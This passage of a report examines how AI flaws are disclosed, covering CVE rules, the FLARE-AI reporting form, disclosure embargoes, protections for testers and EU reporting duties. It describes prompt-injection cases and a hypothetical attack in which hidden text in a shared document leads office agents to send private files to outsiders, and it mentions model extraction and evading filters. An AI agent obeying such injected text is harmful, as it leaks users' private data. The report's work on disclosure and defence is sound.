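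AI companies also set different deadlines for flaws they find in other companies' products and flaws in their own. From January 2027, Anthropic will give other suppliers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that its models find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The policy doesn't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Anthropic says it is shortening the deadline because another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. That seems just as true of bugs in Claude Code. Anthropic plans to negotiate the timetable for a flaw that requires a change to a specification, which would be sensible for any flaw in MCP itself.

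### Less enrichment from the NVD

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cut back its enrichment of CVE records in April 2026. Enrichment means adding details that a CNA may have left out, such as a severity score, a weakness type and a product name in a form that scanners can match. Callahan reports that submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. With less enrichment, users depend more on what the CNA puts in the record.

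At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to tell which products a flaw affects. The problem could be worse for agent tools than for older software, because many agent tools are new, small and easy to confuse, like the two servers called postmark-mcp. Olandt recommended package URLs, a standard notation that identifies a package by its registry, name and version.

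The cut also means fewer independent severity scores. The NVD scored EchoLeak lower than Microsoft did, but another supplier might score its own flaw too low, and users would be less likely to notice. CISA still assesses some records, but scores are optional, so a record for a small MCP server may have none unless the CNA provides one.

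## FLARE-AI and reporting beyond CVE

CVE numbers are only for security vulnerabilities, and people who find one usually have to work out which company to tell before they can get a number. On 1 July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, an online form meant to accept any kind of AI flaw and send one report to everyone who needs it. The form draws partly on a 2024 proposal.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

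Everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so a single mistake is poor evidence of a fault. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

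They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design, which can include bias as well as security problems. The supplier would publish both in an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for. An automated process would help people reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

A supplier could avoid many reports by writing a narrow scope. Anthropic did something similar when it told Guan that its security review wasn't designed to resist prompt injection. The proposal guards against this by letting the scope expand to include common uses the supplier hadn't foreseen, which would probably include reviewing strangers' pull requests.

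Cattell and colleagues found few precedents in the CVE list. One was CVE-2019-20634, for a Proofpoint email filter that revealed its scores. An attacker could use those scores to train a copy of the filter's model and then write emails that would get through. So a form of model extraction had a CVE number years before Carlini and colleagues published their own extraction attack. But when Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, the flaw never got a CVE number, although CERT/CC published a vulnerability note.

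In 2024, CERT/CC published lessons from its own AI cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the new form, cites those lessons as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws through existing procedures, and as evidence that reporting is still fragmented.

The process was untested when the paper came out, as Cattell acknowledges in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*. AI Village, Cattell's group, then tried parts of it at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference. Longpre and colleagues report that participants received model cards and wrote statistically valid reports, and that an independent panel mediated disputes. They consider this proof that the method is feasible. However, it was a single event, and a company that hasn't agreed to a panel can ignore its rulings.

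### Twelve places to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The table shows seven of them, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
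| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any AI system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

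The other five are a second OpenAI form for harmful content, three public or commercial collections of AI flaws, and an OECD framework that isn't yet open to the public. The researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some have probably changed since.

A longer form isn't always more useful. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the flaw is already public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

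Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with others, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers tell competitors about flaws their models may have in common. Anyone who finds such a flaw therefore has to fill in a separate form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

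### How the form works

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps, which amount to the following:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal.
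2. The first two answers determine the type of report. Harm caused by an attacker is a security incident, and other harm is a "real-world incident". If there has been no harm yet, the flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard if not.
3. The reporter identifies the system and describes the flaw and its effects. The form shows only relevant questions, and most are optional. It asks separately how serious the flaw is for individuals and for society.
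4. The reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The form suggests recipients based on the earlier answers.

The report is a structured file that other software can read, and FLARE-AI is designed to convert it for CERT/CC, CISA and other recipients. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

The paper's sample report, which describes the extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues, shows that a structured report can still be wrong. Its answer to the question about harm is yes, although the original researchers saw no immediate practical consequences. It also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the matrices it describes came from the older models ada and babbage. The recipient would still have to check these details.

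Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CERT/CC. Some security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. They asked for an "unknown" option, clearer terms and space to explain each uploaded file. The paper doesn't report how many people took part in these sessions or how long the sessions lasted, and it leaves FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research.

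Adoption is also unclear. The paper describes sending reports to dozens of organisations, but at launch FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered them to only a few. Zhu and colleagues give no figure for reports received.

One connection is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure (CISA's VINCE-NT is a separate portal). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and a specialist AI team review each report sent this way and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and advised on FLARE-AI, adds that they can issue CVE numbers. But a supplier that is a CNA still has the right of first refusal. The connection gives finders an experienced coordinator, which could have helped Khan with Cline, but CERT/CC can't simply overrule a reluctant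 supplier.

### One report about two agents

Suppose a tester finds that text hidden in a shared document can make two companies' office agents send private files to an outsider. The attack works in 30 of 100 attempts on each agent. The companies don't share the vulnerable code, and both are CNAs.

The flaw hasn't harmed anyone yet, but an attacker could use it, so it would count as a vulnerability under FLARE-AI. The table compares the tester's report with a CVE record.

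| Information | In the tester's report | Does a CVE record have a field for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Both agents and their versions | Yes |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection | Yes |
| Severity | High | Yes, but optional |
| Route of access | Each agent's web application | No |
| Success rate | 30 of 100 attempts on each agent | No |
| Session identifiers | Codes for finding the attempts in the companies' logs | No |
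| Policies violated | Each company's rules on private data | No |
| Publication plan | 45 days after the report | No |

A CNA could put some of the missing details in the description, but scanners couldn't easily search for them there. Others, such as session identifiers and publication plans, don't belong in a public record because they are for private discussion between finder and supplier. In this respect a FLARE-AI report is closer to Nakkouch's email to Django than to the CVE record that followed.

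The success rate is different because customers need it too. FLARE-AI has a place for statistical evidence but doesn't require it, so many reports may omit it. That would be a problem here because a company that tried the attack five times would have about a 17 percent chance of seeing it fail every time.

The form would probably suggest both companies and CERT/CC as recipients. Each company would then decide whether to assign a CVE number, and they might decide differently. FLARE-AI's own identifier applies to the report rather than the flaw, so if another tester reported the same attack a week later, that report would get a different identifier. People would still need CVE numbers, or something like them, to know that they were discussing the same flaw.

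### Who should be told

The tester tried the attack on two agents, but it might work on ten more. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre et al., recommends that developers run programmes to coordinate the disclosure of flaws that transfer between systems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to the affected parties. FLARE-AI provides some of the routing such a centre would need, but it can't run the attack on other products.

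FLARE-AI's suggestions depend on the systems the reporter names, so a company the reporter didn't think of may not be notified. McIlvenny similarly says that finders usually don't check every supplier for the same weakness. A coordinator could check them all, or send each likely supplier a test to run on its own product.

Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Django limits that risk by giving distributors the details only about a week before a release. In the hypothetical attack, the tester could tell the two companies and CERT/CC first, and CERT/CC could contact other suppliers once it had reason to think their agents were affected.

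Some incident databases publish what they receive. Longpre and colleagues intend to send databases only public information and reserve the technical details for developers. But the form can preselect databases as recipients, so a tester who has agreed to an embargo should check the recipient list before sending.

### How long to wait without a complete fix

An embargo on a conventional flaw usually ends when a fix is ready. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so waiting for one could mean never publishing. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance. It recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations instead.

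An embargo could work the same way and give suppliers time to reduce the danger without waiting for the model to become immune. The two companies in the example could make their agents ask the user before sending a file to an outsider. That is an ordinary software change, and CERT/CC's default of 45 days seems long enough for it.

Disclosure is harder to time when a second supplier is involved. If one company is ready after ten days and the other wants six months, publishing early exposes the second company's customers, but waiting leaves everyone else's customers uninformed, including those of suppliers nobody has contacted. A fixed date for both, with a short extension for a company that can show progress, would prevent the slowest supplier from controlling the timetable. Others may reasonably prefer a different balance. CERT/CC, after almost three decades of coordinating such cases, wrote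 that many disclosure disputes have no single right answer.

### Does publication help attackers more?

Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up companies' patches for conventional software. This effect is less certain for flaws that have no full patch. An attacker can use a published prompt injection immediately and may try it on products whose suppliers haven't heard of it.

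Cline's case supports both sides. Khan's post got a quick response after private reports had failed, but an attacker may already have used Khan's public test code.

When a finder publishes a vulnerability, customers need to know which products are affected, what an attacker can do and which permissions to turn off. They rarely need the exact text of the attack. Withholding that text stops people who would only have copied it, though a skilled attacker can write a new version. In the example, a notice that described the attack route and told customers to require approval for outgoing files would probably help defenders more than attackers. The case for early publication would be weaker if customers had no setting to change, though they might still decide to stop using the agent.

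### What protects testers

Companies often forbid the techniques that testers need. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, quotes Stanford CRFM's warning that broad readings of a supplier's terms can deter people from looking for flaws, because the terms may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. A company could see 100 test attacks on an agent as abuse and close the tester's account.

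*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside testers as one of three main obstacles. Existing protection is partial. A company can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. In the United States, exemptions to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, also allow some security research.

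A company's safe harbour protects a tester only from claims by that company. Sending one FLARE-AI report to several companies could therefore give a written account of the tests to one that has not promised the tester safe harbour. The sample report on model extraction includes a statement that the attack may have violated OpenAI's terms of service, although the real researchers had OpenAI's permission. The FLARE-AI team noticed part of the problem and changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the first version sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter.

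Testers can leave out their contact details, but suppliers then can't ask them questions or agree on a publication date. Testers would be safer if they read each company's policy before testing, used their own accounts and data, and sent the first report to a coordinator if any policy was unclear.

### The case against a separate system

FLARE-AI could make fragmented reporting worse by adding a thirteenth system. Longpre and colleagues say they want to connect existing systems without replacing them, and the converted report formats support that claim. But until most recipients accept its reports, finders will also have to use the old forms.

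Easier reporting also shifts work to recipients. If 100 people each send a weak report to 12 organisations, staff have to read 1,200 reports. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum already complained of duplicates and plausible but false reports. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI warned that reports of the same attack with small changes in wording could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise similar reports.

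Another objection is that the scope is vague. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw includes violations of an "explicit or implicit policy" about safety, security or other undesirable effects, so an overly flattering answer could qualify. The team chose a broad scope to avoid missing serious problems, and the opening questions help sort reports. Still, a supplier's security staff may be the wrong people to read a report about flattery, and most suppliers whose policies mention hallucinations already exclude them.

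An older Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argues for applying existing disclosure policies to AI. The CVE system may also be more useful for AI flaws than FLARE-AI's paper suggests. That paper claims that only two CVE records related to machine learning exist "to date", repeating a count from 2024. The count is out of date because EchoLeak and other prompt injections have CVE numbers.

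The most serious objection to FLARE-AI is that it can't make anyone respond. CVE rules at least set deadlines and let a Root direct another CNA to assign a number. FLARE-AI's paper describes no deadlines for suppliers and no panel like the one in the 2024 proposal. Cline's staff could have ignored a FLARE-AI report as easily as they ignored Khan's emails, unless CERT/CC had also received it and followed up.

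These objections apply more to a new register than to a new reporting form. A shared form could save finders time while CNAs continue to assign CVE IDs to flaws that qualify as vulnerabilities. Reports of biased or harmful answers would still need to go elsewhere, and FLARE-AI can send them to people who study such answers.

### Whether EU law requires a report

From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

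The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but it defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that criminals had used to steal files from an agent would seem to qualify. The definition has no minimum success rate. The duty to report also doesn't depend on a complete fix, because the final deadline can follow a mitigation. Regulators or courts may still take a narrower view.

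The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak and Comment and Control, wouldn't meet that condition, and neither would the invented attack on two agents unless a malicious actor used it.

Coverage also depends on the type of product. The Act covers a supplier's remote processing when a product needs it to perform one of its functions. It therefore probably covers an installed agent that relies on its maker's servers, but may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. It exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, which excludes many small MCP servers.

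A FLARE-AI report wouldn't satisfy this duty, since the system doesn't prepare submissions for regulators. The notifications to authorities aren't public, so they don't replace a CVE record. But the Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If criminals had used Comment and Control after the duty took effect, and the Act covered Anthropic's action, Anthropic would have had to warn the users who had pinned an old version, who in fact received no warning.
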